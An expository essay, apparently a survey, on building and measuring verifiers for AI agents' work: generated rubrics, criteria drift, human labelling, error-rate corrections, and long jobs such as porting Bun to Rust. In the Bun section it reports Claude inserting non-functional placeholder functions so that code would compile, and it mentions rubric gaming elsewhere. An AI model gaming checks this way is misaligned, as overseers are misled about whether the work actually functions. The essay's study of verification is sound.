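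Suppose the first revenue memo is in euros and the second is in dollars. The program gives a relevance of 0.7 to matching the source and 0.3 to clarity, and both have an importance of 1. Only the first memo matches the source, and the judge prefers it on that criterion, so z is 1.25 for matching the source. The judge finds the second memo slightly clearer, so z is −0.25 for clarity. The margin is 0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.8, which favours the memo in euros.

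During training, Sun, Li and colleagues looked for pairs of answers where the margin favoured the wrong one or was close to zero. A model then wrote more answers that were plausible but worse than the preferred one, and new criteria to tell the two apart. On RubricBench, the finished system scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% when the same judge wrote its own rubrics and 83.1% when it used human ones. On safety, it still trailed human rubrics, scoring 83.8% compared with 92.5%.

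The result shows that people don't have to write a rubric for every request, but they still supplied the standard, because the system learned from more than 36,000 of their preferences. Those preferences came from the HelpSteer3 dataset, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the test, but the two sets may still contain similar requests and reflect similar tastes. A company with unusual standards might need preferences from its own staff. The same paper suggests that newer models gain little from writing their own rubrics, since GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own.

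### Testing criteria on example answers

Rubricon relies on the assumption that a stronger model usually gives better answers than a weaker one, so it doesn't need human preferences. A model writes five draft rubrics and marks sample answers from stronger and weaker models against each criterion. If 80% of the stronger model's answers and 30% of the weaker model's meet a criterion, the difference is 0.5. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average difference across its criteria.

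Rubricon then looks for gaps in the rubric. For example, one model writes an answer to satisfy the whole rubric, another reviews that answer without seeing the rubric, and any fault the reviewer finds can become a new criterion. Finally, Rubricon removes criteria that the weaker model meets noticeably more often than the stronger one, and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues used the finished rubrics to rank answers from eight other models, some newer than the model that wrote the rubrics, and compared the rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The best competing method reached 0.393. A correlation of 0.428 is too low to treat the generated rubrics as substitutes for expert ones, even allowing for the fact that two experts' rubrics would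 not produce identical rankings. On two of the benchmarks, the model also had human-written reasoning or example answers. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, which they say still saves an enormous amount of time.

The assumption about stronger models can also lead Rubricon to remove a good criterion. If the stronger model tends to invent a missing interest rate and the weaker one tends to ask for it, Rubricon would remove the criterion that rewards asking. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) similarly found that selecting criteria by how well they separated real answers kept some that did not suit the task, so the method worked best when the model first had to write relevant criteria. Telling the model what makes a good criterion was not enough, and the criteria still had to be tested on answers.

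### Finding criteria in the differences between attempts

Comparing several attempts at the same job can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. Suppose a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One agent enters formulas, and another pastes in the correct numbers. A rubric that checks only the numbers passes both, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone changes the data. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a system that compares attempts, adds criteria for important differences and repairs criteria that reject good work.

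A test of RubricCraft used 259 spreadsheet tasks from SpreadsheetBench 2, with attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The same judge graded the attempts with either a RubricCraft rubric or a simple one that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the task and the starting workbook. It passed 29.5% of wrong outputs with the RubricCraft rubrics and 42.6% with the simple ones. With the RubricCraft rubrics, it failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker had accepted.

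However, comparing attempts explains little of this improvement. These rubrics used attempts by only one model, most needed no repair, and the repairs based on those attempts didn't change the grading. RubricCraft also had more detailed instructions than the simple method and, unlike it, could see how the benchmark's reference workbook differed from the starting one. The reference workbook is a finished solution, which most new jobs don't have.

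A separate test with attempts from all three models gives better evidence about comparison. It led to repairs on 20 tasks whose rubrics had passed validation with one model's attempts. Other agents reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 made the rubric better, 4 made it worse and 4 made no real difference. They also found errors in the reference workbook on 11 of the 19 tasks, which disagreement with several models had helped expose.

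But some of the repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Hasanbeig and colleagues' system can't easily tell whether three models disagree with a criterion because the criterion is wrong or because they share an error. Agents also did the reviewing, so the count of 11 improvements needs a human check. For now, disagreement between models and a rubric seems most useful as a signal that a person should look at both.

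### When people change their minds

The comparisons so far have treated human criteria as fixed, but people often revise them when they see the work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user edits them. A model then writes several checks for each criterion while the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with the user's marks.

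Nine professionals who build products with language models tried the tool. Marking the outputs helped them work out the criteria they needed for marking. Some went back and changed earlier marks, even when they had started marking before writing any criteria. The study was small, and the researchers supplied the task. But the same thing could happen to the analyst, who might remember the sold division only when she sees a revenue figure that looks too high.

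Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people added and refined criteria after looking at outputs, and raises the question of whether they were discovering what they wanted or just reacting to those outputs. One way to find out is to apply the new criteria to fresh outputs and see whether people still agree with the results. If the analyst adds "must fit on one page" only because the first memo was rambling, she may regret it when a good two-page memo fails.

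Standards can also shift over a longer period. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected people's ratings of AI-generated research ideas in two waves and adjusted its model evaluator to match the first. It used the change in ratings of a control idea to estimate how much people's standards had changed. Without that correction, a system could seem to improve because its raters had become more lenient. A verifier tuned to last year's decisions can likewise fail to match people's current standards.

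Criteria drift weakens the case for a fixed human rubric, but it also shows why the requester has to stay involved. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool that for this reason derives criteria from people's work with actual outputs. Models can help by suggesting criteria that a first list left out. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), comparing answers during training produced criteria that the initial rubrics lacked, such as supporting claims with evidence. It also produced criteria against gaming the rubric, for example by listing too many items. A person can often recognise a good suggestion much faster than she could have thought of it.

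### Checking skills learned from a grader

People wrote the checking skills in VeriHarness, but in a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a skill library from its own failures. They set aside about a quarter of the tasks for testing and used the rest for development. The model studied the verifier's failures on the development tasks, along with the official grader's verdict on each item, and proposed several new libraries per round. A new library replaced the old one only if it did at least as well on the development tasks. A filter rejected libraries that contained reference answers or details identifying particular tasks.

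Starting from an empty library, the model produced one that scored 11.0 points higher than the empty one on the held-out APEX-Agents tasks and 5.7 points higher on SpreadsheetBench 2. It also beat the human-written library on both benchmarks. Starting from the human-written library worked best, raising that library's scores by 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2. These are single point estimates, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

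The learned skills were mostly more specific than the human ones. Of 95 checks in the learned libraries, 5 repeated a human check, 48 turned one into a more concrete procedure, and 42 were new. One check was to read the period in a growth rate's label and confirm that the formula used the matching columns. Another was a rule against treating a recalculation as confirmation just because its result matched the other attempts.

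This is good evidence that a model can work out how to check, and do it better than the people who wrote the first library. It is much weaker evidence that a model can decide what counts as correct, because the verdicts it learned from were based on rubrics written by professionals for APEX-Agents and on comparison with a reference workbook for SpreadsheetBench 2. Hasanbeig and colleagues' reviewers found that the reference was wrong on several SpreadsheetBench 2 tasks. A model may learn to reproduce such errors, and the held-out score would not reveal this if the test tasks contained similar ones.

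### Learning from what people keep

Most companies have no official grader for everyday work, but they have records of what happened to it. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a small critic model that scores the trajectories of coding agents. The team measured critics by AUC, the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

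| Training data | AUC on real outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark-style runs | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Real sessions, with merged code as the sign of success | 0.58 |
| Real sessions, with surviving code as the sign of success | 0.69 |

Critics trained only on benchmark runs were useless for real sessions. OpenHands explains that users' goals change during a session and that there are often no tests to show whether the agent succeeded.

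The outcomes were also scarce. The team divided the sessions into segments, but only about 4% of these had data on whether the code survived, and about 6% had data on whether it was merged. To use the rest, the team labelled every segment with 24 features visible in the trajectory, such as whether the agent misunderstood the user or did more than it should. The critic learned to predict both these features and the outcomes.

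The critic trained on real use also worked on a benchmark, even though critics trained on benchmarks had not been prepared for real use. On SWE-bench Verified tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, using the critic to choose among eight attempts gave a success rate of 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

Nobody had to write a rubric for each change, but the signals still came from people's decisions about what to merge and keep. Those decisions can be poor guides to quality. Bad code may survive because nobody looks at it, and good code may disappear because the company drops a product. An AUC of 0.69 is also far too low to let a critic accept work alone, since the critic would rank a failure above a success in almost a third of pairs. These are the developer's own results, and the score for merged code may be low partly because merging is hard to predict from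 a trajectory.

### Using professional standards

Professions have already written down many of their criteria. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical guidelines to check an agent that diagnoses patients from hospital records. For each diagnosis, the system finds relevant guidelines and asks a model whether each step of the agent's work follows them. The rating is the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

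The system then adds up the evidence from all the steps:

S = Σ log(s / (1 − s))

Ratings above 0.5 raise the total and ratings below 0.5 lower it. Suppose the patient's history fits the guideline well (0.8), the physical examination fits poorly (0.4) and the scan fits very well (0.9). The total is 1.39 − 0.41 + 2.20, about 3.18. A statistical model fitted to cases with known answers converts this total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. The full system combines ratings from several guidelines and gives earlier steps less weight. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the system looks up more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with the main alternatives.

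In a test on 5,000 partial trajectories, the model's ratings significantly separated correct from incorrect diagnoses when it had a guideline, but not when it relied on its own knowledge. Across three diseases, the full system's AUC was above 0.94. Using it to choose among several attempts raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%.

Experts wrote each guideline once and it applied to many patients, which took far less of their time than writing a rubric for every case would. The system still needed some cases with known diagnoses to set its probabilities. It also looks up guidelines for the diagnosis the agent chose, which could favour a wrong diagnosis if the evidence fits that disease fairly well too. Comparing that diagnosis with alternatives helps, but only when the system is already uncertain. Guidelines cover what a profession has agreed on, so the analyst could not use them to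 decide whether to include the sold division.

Standards can also leave room for disagreement. *You can build verifiers for messy problems* (Tao, 2026) describes how the compliance company Vanta built a model that checks whether customers' documents would satisfy an auditor. Auditors may judge the same document differently. Vanta treats their decisions as the closest thing it has to ground truth, but calls this measure "lagging and imperfect".

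Vanta sometimes deliberately makes its checker stricter than an auditor. For example, the checker requires every screenshot to show a date, even if a particular auditor would accept an undated one, because adding a date is easy and makes the evidence stronger. By that auditor's standard, this would be a false rejection, but Vanta considers it correct. To keep the checker from being too strict, Vanta uses another model to flag feedback that is technically right but irrelevant to the audit. Tao gives no accuracy figures, so this example shows how one company sets its criteria but not how well they work.

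### Agreeing on criteria before the work starts

A working agent and a checking agent can also write the criteria together before the work begins. For the revenue job, the worker might propose that the memo state the figure and its source. The checker could add that the source must be the final report and that the currency must match. Once they agree, the worker knows what to deliver, and the checker can't lower its standards unnoticed after seeing the result.

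Two models can agree on a bad contract, because the worker may steer the agreement towards criteria it can easily meet, or both may misread the request in the same way. The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* avoids the first problem by writing its contract without input from the worker, but it loses the worker's knowledge of what is feasible.

Criteria drift creates another difficulty, because a fixed contract can't reflect what the requester learns from the first draft. But if the agents can change the contract, they may drop a condition because the worker failed it. It seems safer to let the agents propose changes and have the requester approve them. A contract like this is short enough for the analyst to read before the agent starts, and she could add a line saying that the figure must exclude the sold division.

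## Measuring a verifier's errors with human labels

An analyst who has approved every line of a contract still doesn't know how often the verifier will misapply it. To find out, people have to judge a sample of the same work and compare their verdicts with the verifier's.

The sample should include work that the verifier rejected. If the analyst rereads only the memos it accepted, she will find the bad ones it wrongly accepted but miss the good ones it wrongly rejected. People should label the sample before they see the verifier's verdicts, since it is easy to go along with an answer that looks reasonable. They also need the same criteria and evidence as the verifier. If they can open the final report and the verifier can read only the trajectory, a disagreement could come from the verifier's poor judgment or from the evidence it lacked. A separate comparison with people who can see everything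 is useful for measuring how often the verifier's verdicts are right about the work itself.

Two people should independently label at least part of the sample. If they disagree on 10% of that part, a verifier that disagrees with one of them on 10% may be about as good as a person.

The most useful results are sensitivity, the share of good work that the verifier accepts, and specificity, the share of bad work that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The verifier that checked 100 revenue memos had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Many studies report mainly the agreement rate, which combines the two into one number.

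### How well judges agree with people

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement between an AI judge and people. The benchmark has 842 tasks based on agent skills, written instructions for a kind of job, such as checking citations. GPT-5.5, working with tools in Codex, marks each attempt against a checklist. Li and colleagues ran this judge twice on Claude Opus 4.8's work on 50 tasks and compared the results with human judgments on 941 decisions. The judge differed from the people on 3.6% of decisions in one run and 3.4% in the other. The two runs differed from each other on 3.3%, about as often as either differed from the people.

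*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports lower agreement in a test of phone agents. The agents work in 26 simulated iPhone apps that hold one fictional user's messages, payments and travel plans. GPT-5.4 Mini judges each attempt from all its screenshots and actions, without tools. Four people each marked a different share of 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Study | Work that people labelled | Agreement on single criteria | Agreement on whole tasks |
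| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 50 tasks, one agent | 96% (kappa 0.90) | Not reported |
| Jang and colleagues | 128 phone tasks, one agent | 86% (kappa 0.69) | 89% (kappa 0.77) |
| Wei and colleagues, model judge | 120 desktop tasks | 92.2% | 79% |

Explicit criteria are one likely reason for the 96%. Two experts edited the SkillForgeBench checklists, splitting compound criteria and giving each one clear conditions for passing and failing. The judge in APEX-Agents, which agreed with experts 98.5% of the time, also graded short statements that were plainly true or false.

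The phone results support this explanation only weakly. The judge made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but disagreed with people on 15.1% of those about what the agent reported and 15.6% of those that required some other interpretation. Twenty-seven criteria are too few to support Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is perfectly reliable on simple visible actions, because a judge with a 10% error rate would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time. The judge also disagreed with people on 11.5% of the criteria about opening an app, which is just as visible as a tap.

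Different judges can also disagree when they use the same explicit criteria. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 mark the same 50 tasks with the same checklists. People found that Opus 4.8, when given the skill's instructions, met every completion criterion on 54% of the tasks. The two GPT-5.5 marking runs put that figure at 52% and 56%, but Sonnet 5.5 put it at 30%, so it must have rejected at least 12 attempts that people passed. GPT-5.5 had drafted the checklists, which may have helped it read them as intended. Both judges ranked the three agents they marked in the same order, so the choice of judge matters less for comparing agents than for deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

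The cases used to test a verifier matter at least as much as the criteria. On the hard near misses in AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a balanced accuracy of only 80.9%. SkillForgeBench uses an agent's ordinary attempts, in which many errors are probably easier to see. Its judge could also open the delivered files, which the AgentHorizon verifiers could not. A company that relies on a figure of 96% agreement could find the same model much less accurate on a different kind of work.

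A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. Jang and colleagues tried six judges on the same 128 phone tasks, and the full-size GPT-5.4 agreed with people least, with a kappa of 0.51. It passed only 1 attempt that people had failed but failed 27 that they had passed. Such a strict judge might still be the best of the six for a job where accepting a bad result would do serious harm, but kappa alone wouldn't show this.

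Neither study measured how often two people agree on the same attempt. In iOSWorld, one person labelled each attempt, and the judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on whole tasks. The annotators may have had different standards, or some may have had harder attempts to mark. Li and colleagues report 95.9% agreement between two experts, but the experts were rating the quality of the tasks and checklists, and ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale counted as agreement.

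A program can sometimes help people choose which cases to review. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that act on images, such as a photo of a poster for an event the user wants to add to a calendar. A program compares the final data with the changes the task should have produced, and a model judge marks the agent's trajectory against a rubric. Among capable agents, 53% of failures came from misreading an image in otherwise correct work. A judge looking at the same image could misread it in the same way, while the program only compares stored records. Cases where the two disagree are therefore good ones for a person to examine, but a random sample is still needed to find errors that both miss.

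Ma and colleagues also use a judge to check whether the simulated user, another model, behaved coherently. Human labellers need a separate label for attempts that failed because the user gave muddled instructions. Otherwise, a judge that correctly attributes such a failure to the user will appear to be wrong.

### Damaging good work on purpose

Testers can get some labels without asking anyone to assess the work. They take work that is known to be good, damage it in a known way and check whether the judge detects the damage. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses this method to test judges that compare two answers. Each pair contains an original and a damaged copy, so the better answer is known in advance. The judge receives each pair in both orders to test whether an answer's position affects its choice.

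For agents, KC describes nine ways to damage a correct trajectory. A program can:

- change the value the agent passes to a tool, or leave out a required value
- add a meaningless value to a tool call
- replace a tool with the wrong one, or insert a call to a tool that does not exist
- remove an intermediate step, or cut the record off halfway
- change the result that a tool returned
- repeat steps, to test whether the judge prefers longer records

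In the revenue job, a tester could edit the record so that it shows the agent opening the draft report instead of the final one. A judge that prefers the altered record to the original has missed the error. Since the tester knows what was changed, the results also show which kinds of error a judge tends to miss.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. KC reports results only for short text answers, not trajectories, with one small model as the judge and ten original answers in each of four languages. The judge picked the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs. KC reports that a combined reliability score fell 23 points from Hindi to Swahili, but the scores are 0.714 and 0.550, a drop of 16 points, or 23%.

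The labels can also be wrong. An answer without numbers has no number to corrupt, and a program that deletes capitalised words has little to delete in Hindi or Arabic, whose scripts have no capital letters. If the damage changes nothing, the right verdict is a tie. Removing a step from a trajectory may also do no harm, for example if the agent opened the same file twice, and the shorter record may even be better. To measure false acceptances, a tester has to confirm that the damage breaks an acceptance criterion, which still takes some human work.

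Artificial damage can also be too easy to spot. Suppose a program changes the revenue in a tool's result from 120 million to 100 million but leaves the rest of the record alone. The record now shows the agent reading 100 million and writing 120 million in the memo, and a judge can catch the contradiction without knowing which figure is right. An agent that had really opened a draft with the 100 million figure would have used that figure throughout. Lù and colleagues avoided this problem in AgentHorizon by having people carry out the wrong version of each task from start to finish, which required 166 hours of recordings. Deliberate damage seems most useful as a quick check after a company changes its verifier's model or instructions. It can't show how often the verifier will be wrong on real work, because the tester chose the mix of errors.

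### What the error rates mean in use

As in the memo example, the share of accepted work that is good also depends on the base rate, the share of all the work that is good. The table shows how a verifier would sort 1,000 attempts if it had GPT-5.5's sensitivity of 71.8% and specificity of 90.0% on the hard AgentHorizon cases.

| Good attempts out of 1,000 | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Share of accepted work that is good | Share of rejected work that is good |
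| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 646 | 10 | 98% | 74% |
| 500 | 359 | 50 | 88% | 24% |
| 100 | 72 | 90 | 44% | 3% |

If only a tenth of the work is good, the verifier accepts more bad work than good, even though it rejects nine bad attempts out of ten, because there are so many bad attempts. With a strong agent, the verifier's acceptances are very reliable, but about three-quarters of its rejections are mistakes. The verifier could therefore accept a strong agent's work on its own, but the work it accepts from a weak agent would need a second check.

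These rates come from deliberately difficult cases, and a verifier should do better on ordinary ones, but the base rate would still matter.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

A company may want to know how often an agent succeeds without having people check every attempt. The verifier's pass rate is a biased answer, because it includes some bad work and leaves out some good work. If θ is the true share of good work, the verifier should pass

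p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the good work it accepts, and the second is the bad work it accepts. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a verifier with the AgentHorizon rates passes 30% of attempts, the estimated share that actually succeeded is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.718 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.618, or about 32%. The correction is small because the wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel. If the verifier passed 50%, the estimate would be about 65%.

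The formula works only if the verifier's error rates are the same on the new work as on the labelled sample. If the new agent makes subtler mistakes, and the verifier rejects only 80% of bad work instead of 90%, then a pass rate of 30% would mean that about 19% of the work is good, but the formula would still give 32%. Sometimes the result is impossible, which is at least a warning. For example, a pass rate of 5% would give an estimate of −8%, because a verifier that accepts 10% of bad work should pass at least 10% of all work.

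The phone tests show how this can happen. Jang and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that people passed 52 of the 128 attempts. (One table gives a lower human pass rate, 35.2%, but the errors and agreement scores all fit 52.) The judge accepted 44 of those 52, a sensitivity of 85%, and rejected 70 of the other 76, a specificity of 92%.

Jang and colleagues then had people label 32 attempts by GPT-5.4 Mini, the same model as the judge. The judge passed 34% of them, while people passed 41%. Correcting the judge's figure with its error rates on Opus 4.6's attempts barely changes it. The reported agreement implies that the judge accepted only 9 of the 13 good attempts, or 69%. On 32 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, it accepted 10 of the 15 good ones. These samples are tiny and one person labelled each attempt, so much of the difference could be chance. Still, the results don't support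 assuming that error rates measured on one agent's work apply to another's.

The number of labels also limits the estimate's precision. AgentHorizon's hard subset has 227 valid and 301 invalid examples, so the 95% margins are about 6 percentage points for sensitivity and 3 for specificity. Even if the verifier judged an unlimited number of new attempts, the estimate of 32% would have a margin of about 5 points. With 25 valid and 25 invalid examples, the margin would be about 16 points.

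Having people label a random sample of the new attempts and counting the good ones can be more precise than correcting for the verifier's errors. With 50 labels, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The correction saves labour only when a company reuses one labelled sample for many agents or many months of work, which is also when the error rates are most likely to change. A sensible compromise is to keep labelling a few new cases and check whether the verifier's error rates on them still match the old ones.

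### How errors add up over criteria

The rates so far are for whole pieces of work. On a checklist, as in the earlier calculation for APEX-Agents, a verifier that makes independent errors and marks each item correctly with probability q will mark all n items correctly with probability qⁿ.

In OpenComputer, the model judge marked 92.2% of items correctly and the hard-coded checker 97.3%. At those rates, the judge would mark a list of 20 independent items entirely correctly only 20% of the time and the checker 58% of the time, so a gap of 5 points per item grows to 38 points for the whole list.

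When work must meet every criterion on a long checklist, these errors can make even a fairly accurate verifier far too strict. A checker with the 97.3% rate that was equally likely to make either kind of mistake would reject 42% of the work that met all 20 criteria, because one wrong mark is enough. It would pass less than 2% of the work that failed exactly one criterion, since it would have to miss that failure and mark the other 19 items correctly. Sonnet 5.5 may be too strict in this way. When it and GPT-5.5 checked Opus 4.8 with the skill against the SkillForgeBench completion criteria, the average share of criteria Sonnet 5.5 marked as met was only about 4 points lower than GPT-5.5's, but the share of tasks on which it marked every criterion as met was 22 points lower.

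Real verifiers judge whole tasks correctly more often than they would if their errors on each check were independent. OpenComputer tasks have an average of 6.9 checks. With independent errors, the model judge would get every check on a task right about 57% of the time, and the checker about 83%. Their verdicts on whole tasks actually matched people's 79% and 94% of the time. The gap is wider in iOSWorld, which has about 8.5 criteria per task. Agreement on each criterion was 86%, which would give less than 30% for whole tasks if errors were independent, but Jang and colleagues found 89%.

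Part of the gap arises because a wrong mark doesn't always change the verdict, and because the iOSWorld judge gave its overall verdict separately from its marks. Errors also cluster. A judge that misreads the screenshot showing the revenue figure may wrongly mark the amount, the currency and the growth rate. If one confusing task gets five wrong marks and four clear tasks get none, four of the five lists are entirely correct, whereas none would be if each task had one wrong mark.

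When a judge's errors cluster, the average looks better, but the errors don't cancel out. If the judge always misunderstands one kind of criterion, every job with that criterion is at risk. More labels of the same easy items won't reveal this, so a labelled sample should cover many tasks and kinds of criterion, even if that means fewer labels from each task.

### How many human labels a verifier can save

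Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to have people label a small sample and let the verifier judge thousands of other attempts. The verifier's verdicts then provide most of the information about the agent's success rate, and the human labels correct their bias. How much this saves depends on r, the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the human labels when both use 1 for good and 0 for bad. With unlimited verdicts and the best possible adjustment,

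labels needed with the verifier = (1 − r²) × labels needed without it

For the verifier that checked the 100 memos, r is 0.42 and r² is 0.18. With this verifier, about 82 labels would therefore give the same precision as 100 labels without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge can save at most half of the human labels if it is right no more often than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to the memo verifier, because it gave the right verdict 87% of the time, while the agent wrote a good memo 90% of the time.

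Suppose 90 of 100 memos are good, and a verifier also judges exactly 90 correctly. Its verdicts are most informative if it rejects all 10 bad memos and 10 good ones. Every memo it accepts is then good, but so are half of the memos it rejects. In this case r² is 0.44, so the verifier saves 44% of the labels. More generally, if a is the share of good work, and a is at least half, such a verifier can save at most 1 − 1/(2a) of the labels. This limit is 29% when 70% of the work is good, and it approaches 50% as the share of good work approaches 100%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found even smaller savings in their experiments.

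The limit applies to measuring an average success rate from a random sample of work that is either right or wrong. It doesn't cover how useful a verifier is for choosing the best of five attempts, which requires no human labels when the choice is made. It also doesn't apply when the verifier is right more often than the agent, which is common on hard tasks because agents still often fail them. In iOSWorld, the judge agreed with people 89% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 41% of attempts. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's was 0.77, so the judge could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to about 59%.

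However, a verifier that is right more often than the agent won't necessarily save many human labels. A verifier with GPT-5.5's error rates on the hard AgentHorizon cases would be right 81% of the time if half the work was good, and would save about 39% of the labels. If the agent improved until 90% of its work was good and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the saving would fall to about 15%. People could save more by labelling extra cases where the verifier is unsure, as long as the calculation allows for the uneven sampling. But unless verifiers improve along with agents, measuring a better agent will depend more on human labels.

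## Jobs of days or weeks: a code port, proofs and research

Human labels are hardest to get for the longest jobs, because a person may need days to judge one attempt. Most tests of verifiers therefore use much shorter jobs. The tasks in APEX-Agents take a professional an hour or two, and the 850 recordings in AgentHorizon average about 12 minutes.

Long tasks are scarce even in tests of the agents themselves. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The new tasks made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But agents soon reached the limit of the new set too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found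 that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is about the most METR can measure without new tasks.

The evidence on longer jobs comes mainly from individual cases. The people in charge of these jobs started with very different standards, from a nearly complete set of tests to an expert's judgment alone.

### A code port with a million checks

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Zig programmers have to free memory by hand, and mistakes in this had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns code into runnable software, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest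 in presenting the project as a success.

The acceptance test already existed. Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they run the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, they make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the Rust version after it passed all the tests on six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

The old program provided a second standard. Sumner wanted a nearly line-by-line translation that behaved as the original did, so a reviewer could compare each new file with the old one. Barr and colleagues call this kind of standard a derived oracle. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. He tried the process on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448.

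At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers worked in separate conversations and never saw the writer's reasoning. Another copy then made the corrections.

In one case, the new code called a software library to close a channel between two programs. The library closes it a moment later and then frees the channel's memory. But Rust would already have freed that memory, so the library would have used it after it was freed, then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault before the merge.

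Song's experiment found almost no benefit from having a model review its own work in a new conversation. Bun's reviewers caught real faults in work by the same model, but Sumner does not report how many they missed, or whether they would have caught as many in the original conversation. During the translation, Bun's reviewers also had a working program to compare with, which Song's reviewer did not.

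The first full draft had about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner set an intermediate criterion that every part must compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with placeholders that compiled but did not do what the functions were supposed to do. Instead of repairing the code by hand, Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. He says the problem stopped within a few hours.

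The finished change added about a million lines. Sumner compared a lot of the code with the original, but he mostly checked whether the process was working. He read the guide and the agents' output, and checked whether the reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried several commands himself.

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one assertion in the Zig code, a line that stops the program if a condition is false, also added a file to a list that the development server uses to refresh web pages. Zig runs such a line in every build. The Rust equivalent runs in the build that developers use for debugging but not in the one that users get, so users' copies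 of Bun never added the file and some pages failed to refresh.

In another case, Claude had left a value of 64, marked as temporary in a comment, where the original code had a much larger one. The change cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.

The tests evidently did not cover these cases. The smaller limit also exposed an old error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. An exact translation keeps the original's mistakes, and a reviewer who only compares the two versions has no reason to flag them.

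The tests could also be too strict. One test, meant to check that Bun did not crash, gave it a file with tables nested 25,000 deep and required an error message. The Rust version needs less working memory for such files, so it read this one without an error and failed the test.

The 19 faults are a minimum, because Bun's regular release had not yet switched to Rust. But the new code was already in wide use. Sumner says Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since a version released on 17 June, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the unreleased version of Bun in his own copy. Sumner's team also ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read files, on automatically generated input 100 billion times. This led to about 15 proposed repairs, although some of the faults may have predated the port.

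The agents' work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. But the $165,000 doesn't include the cost of writing the tests, which had built up over the five years since he started Bun. A company without such tests would have to write them first or accept much weaker evidence that the port works.

### What a proof checker establishes

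An open problem in mathematics has no earlier solution to compare with, and experts may need a long time to check a proposed proof. In February, OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten other problems, all open for at least a decade, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They include results on two problems about networks posed by Paul Erdős. This time, OpenAI also released versions of the proofs in Lean.

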